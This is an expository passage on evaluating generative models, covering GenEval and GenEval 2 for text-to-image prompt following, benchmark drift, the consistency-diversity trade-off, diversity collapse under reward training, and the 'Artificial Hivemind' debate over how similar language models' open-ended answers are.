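People mostly steer a text-to-image generator through the prompt, so its controllability is how closely each image matches its prompt. FID cannot measure this. If a generator's outputs were shuffled among its prompts, so that a request for two cats returned a photograph of a harbour, its FID would not change.

### CLIPScore and what it misses

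CLIPScore compares each image with its own prompt. It relies on CLIP, a network that learned to place photographs and their captions close together in one shared embedding. The score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings:

CLIPScore = cos(f(image), f(prompt))

CLIPScore needs no reference set, and it easily separates a picture of a dog from a picture of a bus. It does much worse on the number and position of objects, probably because of how CLIP was trained. CLIP learned to pick the right caption for a photograph out of a batch, which mostly requires recognising the things in the picture, since the wrong captions seldom describe the same things in a different number or arrangement. "A dog left of a cat" and "a cat left of a dog" contain the same words, and a network can do well in training while giving them nearly the same embedding.

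CLIPScore also doesn't show why an image scored low. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) proposed checking each of a prompt's requirements separately. On prompts that specify a number of objects, this method agreed with people 22 percentage points more often than CLIPScore did.

### Six tasks and an object detector

GenEval has 553 prompts, made by filling templates with random choices. The objects come from the 80 kinds labelled in COCO, the set of everyday photographs mentioned earlier, because most object detectors were trained on it.

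| Task | Prompts | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a bench | The object is there |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a bench and a kite | Both are there |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of three kites | The number, from 2 to 4 |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red bench | The object's colour |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog left of a cat | Left, right, above or below |
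| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a red bench and a blue kite | Each object has its own colour |

Suppose a generator receives the prompt about the dog and the cat, and returns an image 512 pixels wide.

1. A detector called Mask2Former draws a box around every object it recognises and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval discards boxes below 0.3. If no dog or no cat remains, the image fails.
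2. The program finds the centre of each box. If the dog's box runs from pixel 40 to pixel 240 and the cat's from 260 to 460, the centres are at 140 and 360, which is 220 pixels apart.
3. The centres must be further apart than a margin that grows with the size of the boxes. If the margin is a tenth of the boxes' combined width, it is 40 pixels here. The dog is therefore left of the cat, and the image passes.

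For counting, GenEval raises the confidence threshold to 0.9, because the detector tends to produce too many doubtful boxes when an image contains several objects of one kind. For colours, it cuts out the object, paints the background grey and uses CLIP only to choose that object's colour from phrases such as "a photo of a red bench" and "a photo of a blue bench".

An image passes only if it meets every requirement. The overall score is the average of the pass rates on the six tasks. The program also records a reason for each failure. *LEDGE* (2026), a study of systems that correct their own images, turns reasons such as "expected handbag≥4, found 2" into editing instructions, in this case to add two handbags so that there are exactly four. It could interpret the recorded reasons for all 3,802 failed images.

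To test the method, Ghosh and colleagues collected five people's judgements on each of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with people 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between two people. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. CLIPScore agreed with people on 80% of all the images and 87% of the unanimous ones, even though the researchers chose its best pass/fail cutoff for each task. CLIPScore did slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours.

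The detector had known weaknesses. It sometimes merged overlapping objects of the same kind, and it handled clip art badly. The colour check made errors on objects with holes, because the background showed through. These weaknesses didn't matter much in 2023, when generators made far larger mistakes than the detector. The best model in the study got 61% of images right overall, and no model exceeded 15% on position.

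### Benchmark drift

Generators improved quickly after that, but the detector stayed the same. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether GenEval's scores still matched people's judgements. They ran GenEval's prompts through eight generators released between 2022 and 2025, and three people judged every image. They collected 23,226 judgements, including those of a second set of images made from reworded prompts.

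The table shows the results for the original prompts, as percentages of images that pass. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Judge with a constant 15% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 44.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 67.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 68.9 |
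| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 80.2 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human judgments for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Reported gains for new generators on this benchmark are often two or three points, so a 17.7-point error can easily reverse a ranking. Gemini ranked first in human judgments but third on GenEval, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel.

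Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. They explain that the detector and CLIP learned from older images, which today's generated images resemble less and less. For example, a good picture of a suitcase under a table shows the suitcase between the table's legs, so the two bounding boxes overlap heavily and their centres lie close together. GenEval's margin rule would probably fail this image, while a weaker generator that put the suitcase on the floor well below the table would pass.

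Some of the widening gap would appear even if the detector had not got worse. Suppose it always fails 15% of correct images and passes 15% of incorrect ones, roughly consistent with the 17% disagreement in 2023. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 these errors almost cancel out, since 0.85 × 42.5 + 0.15 × 57.5 = 44.8. Gemini makes so few incorrect images that nearly all the errors lower its score, giving a prediction of 80.2. These predictions are within 3.3 points of GenEval's score for seven of the eight generators. Only Gemini's score, 4.8 points below its prediction, clearly suggests that the detector is less accurate on newer images. Much of the drift may therefore come from generators improving while the detector's error rates stayed the same.

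The prompts had also become too easy. Many systems now expand a short prompt into a detailed description before generating the image. With this rewriting, people judged about 95% of images correct for FLUX.1-dev, Bagel and Qwen-Image, and 96.7% for Gemini. Differences between generators near that ceiling are weak evidence of which one follows instructions better. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), a paper on training image models on their own corrections, therefore warns against treating a GenEval score below 0.95 as an equal shortfall in correctness.

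### An audit of 227 failures

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that draws an image, tests it against a fixed list of the prompt's requirements, and then edits it or starts again. GenEval marked 227 of the system's images as incorrect. Mun, Cho and Ok had GPT-5.5, a newer model from OpenAI, recheck these images, and it judged 190 of them (84%) to be correct.

| Task | Failed by GenEval | Judged correct by GPT-5.5 |
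|---|---|---|
| Single object | 3 | 3 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Colours | 41 | 29 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 |

The system scored 90.0% on GenEval. If GPT-5.5 was right, and the images that passed were also correct, the true score would be about 98%. But the audit covered only failures, so it could only raise the score, and it covered only one system. The researchers had reason to discount GenEval, because their system trailed two rivals on it. One rival, which generated 32 images and used another model to choose the best, scored 96.4%. That result also shows that the detector does not fail a fixed share of every system's correct images. A model that picks the clearest of 32 images may also be picking the ones that are easiest for a detector to recognize.

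### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2, by Kamath and colleagues, replaces the prompts with 800 harder ones. The new prompts combine 40 objects, half of them outside COCO, with colours, materials, patterns, numbers up to seven, and relations such as "behind" and "chasing". The benchmark measures a prompt's difficulty in atoms, the separate facts that an image must get right. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms: the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. GenEval 2 has 100 prompts at each level from three atoms to ten.

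People judged each atom separately on half of the benchmark. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, getting 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If each atom had an independent 85.3% chance of success, about 38% of prompts would be entirely right, which is close to the observed 35.8%.

Most newer automatic judges are visual question-answering models, which take an image and a question and return an answer. Kamath and colleagues built on two existing ways of using them. VQAScore asks a single question, whether the image shows the whole prompt, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. TIFA has a language model break the prompt into several questions and counts the share of right answers. Soft-TIFA combines the two. Templates produce one question per atom, so no atom goes missing, and the score uses the probability P(aᵢ) that the judge gives to the right answer for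 atom i. There are two ways to average over the N atoms:

Atom-level score = (P(a₁) + … + P(a_N)) / N

Prompt-level score = (P(a₁) × … × P(a_N))^(1/N)

Suppose an image shows three pink pigs standing beside a sheep. The judge gives the right answers probabilities of 0.95 for the number, 0.99 for the colour, 0.99 for the pigs, 0.98 for the sheep and 0.10 for the jumping. The atom-level score, an arithmetic mean, is 0.80. The prompt-level score is 0.62 because it is a geometric mean, which a single low value reduces more.

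A person would mark this prompt as failed, so 0.62 is still too high. Scores are too high across the benchmark as well. Without prompt rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a prompt-level score of 44.6%, while people found that it got 31.0% of prompts right. Soft-TIFA ranks generators in largely the same order as people do. Later papers sometimes call its prompt-level score "prompt-level accuracy", but it isn't the percentage of prompts that a generator satisfies.

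To compare judges, Kamath and colleagues used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Prompt-level Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, against 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA, all with the same underlying model, Qwen3-VL. They repeated the test with two older versions of the model, from August 2024 and January 2025, and VQAScore became less accurate on images from generators released after the judge. This is better evidence of a judge becoming outdated than the widening gap on GenEval, because AUROC doesn't depend directly on how many of a generator's images are correct. Soft-TIFA declined less. The researchers suggest that small questions may be less sensitive to changes in the look of images, but warn that Soft-TIFA could also drift over a longer period.

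By late 2026 generators had made some progress on the new benchmark. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) tested two of the strongest open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, which already scored at least 0.95 on 11.6% to 18.8% of the prompts, and concentrated on the prompts they still failed. Mun and colleagues' system, which may draw or edit up to 32 times per prompt, raised a smaller FLUX.2 model's prompt-level score from 34.2% to 71.5%. It was well ahead here of the two rivals that had beaten it on the original GenEval.

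### Consistency, diversity and realism

A picture of exactly three pink pigs jumping over a sheep satisfies GenEval 2 even if the generator can draw the scene only one way. In *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (2024), Astolfi, Careil and colleagues measured how variety changes when a generator follows its prompt more closely. Their "consistency" corresponds to controllability and their "realism" to quality.

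Each generator produced ten images for each of 5,000 COCO captions. In the definitions below, f(x) is the embedding of image x from DreamSim, which combines several networks and correlates well with human perception of similarity.

- Consistency is the share of questions about the prompt that a question-answering model answers correctly from the image. For "two planes flying in the sky over a bridge", a question might be whether there are two planes.
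- Diversity depends on the average of cos(f(yᵢ), f(yⱼ)) over all pairs of images drawn for the same prompt. The lower this similarity, the more diverse the images.
- Realism is the cosine similarity between a generated image and the closest real image for the same prompt, averaged over the generated images.

They also computed precision and recall over the whole collection, ignoring which prompt produced which image. The choice between whole-collection and per-prompt measurement matters most for diversity. PerCo, a model that compresses and reconstructs images, had the highest recall of the models that start from an image as well as text, because its outputs covered the range of real photographs. But it had the lowest diversity per prompt, because its reconstructions of any one photograph looked almost the same. A user who wants ten ideas for one poster needs the per-prompt figure.

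### Guidance and filtering

The guidance scale is the main setting with which users trade variety for obedience. At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model can make two predictions, one with the prompt and one without. Astolfi and colleagues write the combination as

y = λ g(z, p) + (1 − λ) g(z, ∅)

where z is the noise, p the prompt, ∅ an empty prompt, g the model's output and λ the guidance scale. Rearranging it gives g(z, ∅) + λ (g(z, p) − g(z, ∅)), so the program starts from the prediction without the prompt and moves λ times the difference that the prompt makes. At λ = 1 it uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt. If some value in the image is 0.1 without the prompt and 0.4 with it, λ = 3 gives 1.0, well beyond what the model itself predicted. Anything that distinguishes pictures of dogs from pictures in general becomes exaggerated, and unusual pictures of dogs become rarer.

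Top-m filtering generates several images for one prompt, ranks the finished images by a score such as CLIPScore, and keeps the m with the highest scores. Keeping two out of ten discards more failures than keeping eight, but it also discards any correct images that get a low CLIPScore because they are atypical.

In the experiments, raising the guidance scale usually increased consistency and lowered diversity. Most of the gain in consistency came between scales of 1.01 and 3. Beyond 7.5, realism mostly stopped improving, and very high values made it worse for most models. Filtering had similar but weaker effects, raising consistency less and lowering diversity less.

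### Drawing a Pareto front

Because these settings can change any model's results substantially, comparing generators at a single setting has the same problem as comparing language models at a single temperature. Astolfi and colleagues ran every model at many combinations of settings and plotted each combination as a dot with, for example, consistency on one axis and diversity on the other. The Pareto front is the set of dots for which no other dot is better on one property without being worse on the other.

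Suppose five settings give these scores, where higher is better for both.

| Setting | Consistency | Diversity | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 0.86 | 0.52 | Yes |
| C | 0.84 | 0.45 | No, B is better on both |
| D | 0.93 | 0.35 | Yes |
| E | 0.91 | 0.30 | No, D is better on both |

No user has a reason to choose C or E. Which of A, B and D is best depends on how much variety the user needs. If A and B come from one model and D from another, neither model is better overall.

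The study found this kind of split among four versions of Stable Diffusion. XL, the newer model, reached the highest consistency, with at least 95% of questions answered correctly. The older versions, 1.5 and 2.1, made up the more diverse part of the front. XL-Turbo, a faster model derived from XL, was about as realistic as XL by the per-prompt measure but considerably less diverse. Realism and consistency tended to rise together, while diversity fell as either rose. Astolfi and colleagues conclude that progress up to then had reduced variety.

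They repeated the analysis with photographs of everyday objects from six world regions, using prompts such as "a car in Africa". Version 1.5, the oldest, appeared on the front for every region. The differences between regions grew at the realistic end of the fronts, and the researchers suggest that pursuing realism may strengthen stereotypes.

The trade-off arises partly because the diversity measure doesn't check whether images match the prompt. If the prompt is "a dog holding a frisbee" and a generator produces one image of a dog, one of an empty lawn and one of a frisbee on a table, it gets credit for variety. Correcting those errors lowers the diversity score even if the generator can still draw every kind of dog. The min-p researchers avoided a similar problem in their arithmetic tests by measuring diversity only among correct solutions. But removing errors doesn't seem to explain all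 of the loss here, because in the sample pictures the more consistent models also varied less in colour and background, which the prompts had left open.

The choice of embedding also affects the results, as it does with FID. When the researchers measured realism and diversity with precision and recall, Stable Diffusion XL was far from the Pareto front with Inception-v3 embeddings but on it with DreamSim. They think Inception-v3 penalised XL's smooth images for lacking fine detail.

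Later work complicates the finding that realism and consistency rise together. Hall, Mañas and colleagues (2024), in *EvalGIM*, drew the same kind of plots during the training of a generator. Consistency rose steadily and then levelled off, while measures of quality and diversity fluctuated. They also found that the ranking of models by consistency could change with the metric. When Mun and colleagues' system revised its images to satisfy GenEval 2 prompts, VQAScore rose by 0.055 on average, but an automatic rating of visual quality fell by 0.03 on a five-point scale. That drop is tiny, and in a separate study with different prompts, people found no significant difference in quality between the system's images and single attempts by the generator it used. But the drop suggests that past a certain point, following the prompt more closely may no longer improve the picture.

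### Training on the score

Guidance and filtering leave the generator as it was. Since about 2023 researchers have also trained generators directly on scores like these, with reinforcement learning. One widely used method, Flow-GRPO, draws a group of images for each prompt, scores them and compares each score with its group:

advantage = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R)

If one image in a group of four passes GenEval and the others fail, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful image has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed image has −0.58. Training then makes the steps that led to the successful image more likely and the steps that led to the failed images less likely.

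Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt such a rise, so Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested the trained model on 398 new prompts. For each prompt, the trained model made one image, while the untrained model made 16 and a vision-language model picked the best. People found the trained model's image correct for 75.9% of prompts and the untrained model's for 70.4%, a lead of 5.5 points. The lead was 10.8 points when a judge built like GenEval, with a detector and a CLIP colour check, scored the same images. Of the images people found correct, this judge passed 90% of the trained model's but only 79% of the untrained model's. Training had raised the score partly by making images that this kind of judge accepts more readily.

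The rest of the improvement was real, and most of it concerned position. On prompts such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza", a person could find a correct image among eight from the untrained model for 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. On prompts without a position, looking through about three images from the untrained model worked as well as taking one from the trained model. Automatic judges could also understate the improvement. A vision-language judge, similar to the model that had picked the best of 16 images, gave the trained model no lead because it accepted many of that model's mistakes in picking. Bhatnagar therefore recommends checking selected images by hand.

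Many other systems train on scores that predict human preference. Yu and Lu found that one of these, PickScore, now gives nearly the same high score to almost everything that strong generators make. Across 307,772 images from four generators, it agreed with GenEval 2 on which of two images for the same prompt was better only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. They instead rewarded each GenEval 2 atom separately, so that training could strengthen the part of an image that got the number right even if the colour was wrong. On the hardest prompts, their method improved the two generators by 1.9 to 3.1 times as much as Flow-GRPO did. However, their reward used the same question-answering model that GenEval 2 uses as its standard judge. Bhatnagar's results suggest that part of such an improvement could disappear if a different model or people judged the images.

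### Collapsed diversity and attempts to prevent it

Reward training can also damage qualities that the score does not measure. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, distinguish semantic collapse, in which images stop showing recognisable content, from diversity collapse, in which they become alike. They detect diversity collapse by averaging the distances between pairs of images in two embeddings. When they used two existing methods to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a score for beauty, both reached high scores, but diversity and agreement with the prompt fell sharply. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same pattern across much of the field, where training often concentrates on a narrow set of high-scoring images.

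Collapse follows from the objective. Suppose a generator answers "a dog" with photographs half the time and watercolours half the time, and the reward is 1.0 for photographs and 0.8 for watercolours. The highest average reward comes from drawing only photographs, even though watercolours score almost as well. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best solution is then

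p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ)

where p₀ is the original generator's distribution, r is the reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.2 the generator should draw photographs 73% of the time and watercolours 27%, and with λ = 1 the split is 55% to 45%. As λ approaches 0, the watercolours disappear. The formula has the same shape as the one for temperature in language models, with the reward in place of the word's score.

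Kang and colleagues use this penalty and also store earlier images, including rare ones with high rewards, so the generator can learn from them again. They plot diversity against reward throughout training so that methods can be compared at the same reward. Otherwise, a method that merely stopped training earlier would look more diverse. At the same reward, their method kept more diversity than the alternatives.

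Several methods from late 2026 take other approaches. "Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization" uses the rewards of a group of images to set a target distribution over that group, so training aims for a spread of images and not just the best one. Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, leave the generator unchanged and train a second network to adjust the random noise each image starts from, to produce images with higher rewards. They prove an upper limit on how far the adjusted noise can differ from ordinary noise. This limit grows with the square of the size of the adjustments, so they penalise large adjustments. They report higher rewards with quality and diversity largely intact.

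*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) presents a training method meant to produce each kind of output in proportion to its reward. In a simple navigation task with several good solutions, ordinary GRPO training collapsed, while the modified version came close to the intended proportions. For images, the method trains a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before a generator draws it. Both the rewritten prompts and the images became more varied while keeping the meaning of the original request.

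## Open-ended answers: the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

A GenEval prompt specifies what an image must contain, so a program can reject an image that lacks it. Most requests for writing specify much less. If someone asks for a metaphor about time, a river, a thief and a candle are all acceptable, and a model that picks the river every time is never wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers to such requests on a large scale and reported that language models repeat themselves and one another. Other researchers have reproduced their main measurement, and the dispute is about what to compare it with.

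### From embeddings to a diversity score

Mean pairwise similarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs, which earlier sections used to measure diversity. Rao's quadratic entropy averages the dissimilarity, 1 minus the cosine, over every ordered pair of the n answers, including each answer paired with itself:

Q = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ))

The two measures carry the same information, because mean pairwise similarity equals 1 − Q × n/(n − 1).

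*The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts a diversity measure from ecology to items that resemble one another to different degrees. Ecologists often report a forest's diversity as an effective number of species. A forest of 99 oaks and one birch contains two species, but its effective number is close to 1. Calculating the Vendi Score takes three steps.

1. Fill a table K, with n rows and n columns, with the similarity of every answer to every other. Each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself.
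2. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues, λ. These are numbers that sum to 1 and describe how the answers spread over independent directions.
3. Take the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues.

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Suppose a model gives four answers, two identical river metaphors and two identical thief metaphors, and the river and thief metaphors have a similarity of 0. Dividing the similarity table by 4 gives two 2 × 2 blocks filled with 1/4, and zeros elsewhere. Each block has one eigenvalue of 1/2 and one of 0. The entropy of these eigenvalues is ln 2, so the score is exp(ln 2) = 2. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that such a set is as diverse as two completely dissimilar samples. The score always lies between 1 and n.

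| Four answers | Mean pairwise similarity | Rao's Q | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Two identical pairs, similarity 0 between the pairs | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Every two answers have a similarity of 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 3.46 |
| All completely dissimilar | 0.00 | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| Two identical pairs, similarity 0.7 between the pairs | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.53 |

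Mean similarity and Rao's Q give the same result for two pairs of duplicates as for four different but related answers, but the Vendi Score distinguishes them. In the last row, the embeddings of two different ideas have a similarity of 0.7, so an even split between the ideas gives a mean similarity of 0.8 and an effective number of only about 1.5.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to the rest of the Hill numbers, a family of effective numbers that differ in how much weight they give to rare items. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, counted 21 embedding-based diversity measures, some of them the same calculation under different names. They tested them all on sets of 10,000 items, varying one component at a time: the number of categories (variety), how evenly items were spread over them (balance) and how different the categories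 were (disparity). Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three components. Graph entropy did best overall.

One weakness of the average is that it rises little when an already diverse set becomes more diverse. If a set divides evenly among ten unrelated topics, Rao's Q is 0.90, and with fifty topics it is 0.98, while the effective number rises from 10 to 50.

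### Infinity-Chat

Jiang and colleagues collected their prompts from WildChat, a public record of real conversations with chatbots. They kept English requests of 15 to 200 characters and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out those with many possible good answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has about 26,000 queries. More than half ask for creative content, such as a joke about electric vehicles or a short poem about watching a sunset.

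For a subset of the queries, they then sampled 50 answers per query from each of more than 70 models and embedded the answers with one of OpenAI's embedding models. The mean pairwise similarity of the 50 answers exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-query pairs. Answers to unrelated prompts, which they used for comparison, had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers. For each query, the researchers pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. These came from about eight models on average. Sometimes two models returned exactly the same text.

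The best-known example in "Artificial Hivemind" is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". The paper plotted the 25 models' answers in two dimensions and reported two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. It also tested min-p sampling, the disputed method for making text more varied, but 81% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. The paper concluded that developers would have to change how they train models to fix the problem.

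Answers to more open-ended queries were only slightly less similar. Across 42 models, the average similarity was 0.800 for queries the researchers classed as highly open-ended and 0.837 for the others.

### A harder null distribution

A null distribution gives the scores to expect if the effect in question were absent. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published a re-examination of the hivemind study, using answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They found that answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, and that 99.95% of such pairs fell below a threshold of 0.8. But such a pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two people who wrote coherent answers to the same question would easily score higher than that pair.

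Schaeffer and colleagues therefore proposed a null made of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. They built it in two ways:

- For 50 prompts, a program grouped the embeddings into clusters, and the researchers compared answers from different clusters. The median similarity was 0.72.
- For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that had written none of the answers, read 100 answers per prompt and assigned each to one core idea. Answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70.

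| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported for min-p sampling | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs from different clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs with different ideas, according to Claude Fable 5 | 54% | 20% |

We should therefore expect two different ideas about the same topic to have a similarity above 0.7. But pairs from the original study pass the 0.8 threshold 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas, so part of the hivemind effect remains under the stricter null.

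Both versions of the null have weaknesses. The clusters come from the same embeddings that supply the similarities, and for 34 of the 50 prompts the clustering program failed to find usable groups, so the researchers used another program set to produce five. With three or eight groups instead, the median stayed between 0.715 and 0.728. Both versions also use answers from models, so if models share a style that makes even their different ideas sound alike, the null includes some of the homogeneity it is meant to reveal.

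The new null is also too strict in one respect. It assumes that no two answers share an idea, which would not be true of any group of people. People asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a" would mostly write "bee". The right comparison for judging models lies somewhere between the two nulls, and finding it requires answers from people.

Cosine similarity is also a weak guide to whether two answers share an idea. Using Claude Fable 5's labels, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that a random pair of answers with the same idea scored higher than a random pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

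### The river and its long tail

To check the claim about two clusters, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time, 50 from each of the 15 recent models in their metaphor experiment. Claude Fable 5 listed everything each answer compared time to, using only the text. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Another 33 comparisons were less common, most of them rare. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors.

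The original data showed the same pattern. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues collected from the 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and the weaving family, the second cluster they named, in only 3.3%. A two-dimensional plot can easily mislead here. In the new data, the two plotted dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding model.

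The corrected description does not make the models look more creative. Much of the long tail came from five models that often answered with a list of several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The effective number of comparisons, calculated from their shares as ecologists do for species, was 6.2 for all answers but 1.86 for single-metaphor answers. The shares show one dominant answer and several rare ones, rather than the two nearly equal clusters that 1.86 alone would suggest.

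Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the remedy depends on the shape of the distribution of answers. Other metaphors already appear occasionally, so a better prompt might bring them out, whereas models that had only two metaphors would need retraining to produce a third. This is plausible for the models that offer menus, but the researchers did not test whether every model has its own long tail.

Time was also a favourable example for the hivemind claim because, of twelve topics, it had the highest average similarity among answers from the same model, at 0.854. Food had the lowest, at 0.741. Claude Fable 5's labels showed a similar pattern, with the most common idea accounting for 68% of the labelled answers about time and 23% of those about nature. The overall average similarity of about 0.8 was in line with the original study, so newer models had not become more varied by this measure.

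### Do different models give the same answers?

The finding that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models also needs a comparison. If each model's answers occupied a separate region, all 50 would come from one model. If it made no difference which model had written an answer, the 50 would come from about 22 of the 25 models, as in a random draw from the pool. Eight is closer to the first case. But neither case shows how many people the 50 most similar answers would come from if 25 people had written 50 answers each, so the number alone cannot establish a hivemind.

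Rao's quadratic entropy (Q) allows a more direct calculation, because the diversity of a pooled set equals the average diversity within each model plus the diversity between the models' averages. In the new metaphors, Q was about 0.341 for all answers to a topic and 0.191 within a single model. The difference of 0.150, or 44% of the total, is variation between models. This difference would be close to zero if the models all answered like copies of one another. Some of it may reflect style or length, though, because embeddings are affected by both.

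### Rewording the prompt

Jiang and colleagues inferred from the failure of min-p sampling that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure doesn't show that other methods that take little compute would fail too, and that nobody has shown that min-p increases diversity. Jiang and colleagues' study also contained no experiment in which changing the training made answers more varied.

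They tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt, all chosen in advance. The poet prompt from the section on temperature had the largest effect. They measured the change with effective rank, a relative of the Vendi Score that subtracts the average embedding and then counts directions of variation. The two pairs of identical metaphors in the earlier example would score 1, because they differ along a single line. Under the poet prompt, the average effective rank of one model's answers rose from 17.4 to 28.9, and the effective rank of all models' answers together rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The answers were about a quarter shorter, so the increase was not a side effect of longer text.

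The number of ideas changed much less. Claude Fable 5 again sorted samples of 100 answers per topic into ideas, and the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the most common idea's share of the answers that the model could classify fell from 48% to 34%.

These results may mean that the new prompts changed mainly vocabulary and sentence structure, which embeddings register as diversity. Or the prompts may have produced many new ideas that were too rare to count, because the procedure ignored any idea with fewer than ten answers. The share of answers that fitted no counted idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, but the experiment cannot show whether those answers contained one-off ideas or vague metaphors.

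*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) also measured quality, which the rewording experiment had left out. Its method searches for a set of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Among prompts whose answers pass a quality threshold, it keeps those that make the model behave as differently as possible from the prompts already chosen. It then picks one at random for each answer. Averaged over four tasks and three open models, an LLM judge's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 changed as follows.

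| | Ordinary sampling | Set of system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 1.92 | 3.43 |
| Novelty | 1.00 | 3.34 |
| Quality | 3.72 | 3.30 |

Varying the prompt therefore increased diversity a lot with a modest loss of quality, at least by the judge's ratings. The novelty gain is less impressive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues define novelty as distance from a base model's usual answers, so ordinary sampling was almost certain to get the lowest possible score.

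### What people would have written

Schaeffer and colleagues regard the lack of a human baseline as the biggest gap in the evidence. The hivemind warning that models will narrow human expression holds only if their answers vary less than what people would write for the same prompts. The river metaphor for time is a poor example of this narrowing, because people have compared time to a river at least since the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. A model that overuses the metaphor could be failing to be creative or accurately imitating human habits.

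Collecting human answers has become difficult because the people researchers usually pay to write them online can now paste the question into a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts but did not use the results, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They recommend attention checks and some way of verifying where each answer came from.

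In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (October 2026) got around the problem by using OpenAssistant2, an existing set of conversations written by volunteers, in which some prompts have answers from three or more people. They chose 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages and sampled 50 answers to each from 23 open models. Besides embeddings, they used a measure that needs no neural network. It divides the number of four-character sequences that two answers share by the number that occur in either.

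| Two answers to the same prompt | OpenAI embedding | BGE-M3 embedding | Shared four-character sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.275 |
| From two different people | 0.657 | 0.727 | 0.133 |

In all 13 languages and by every measure, a model's answers resembled one another more than different people's answers did. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the difference in similarity.

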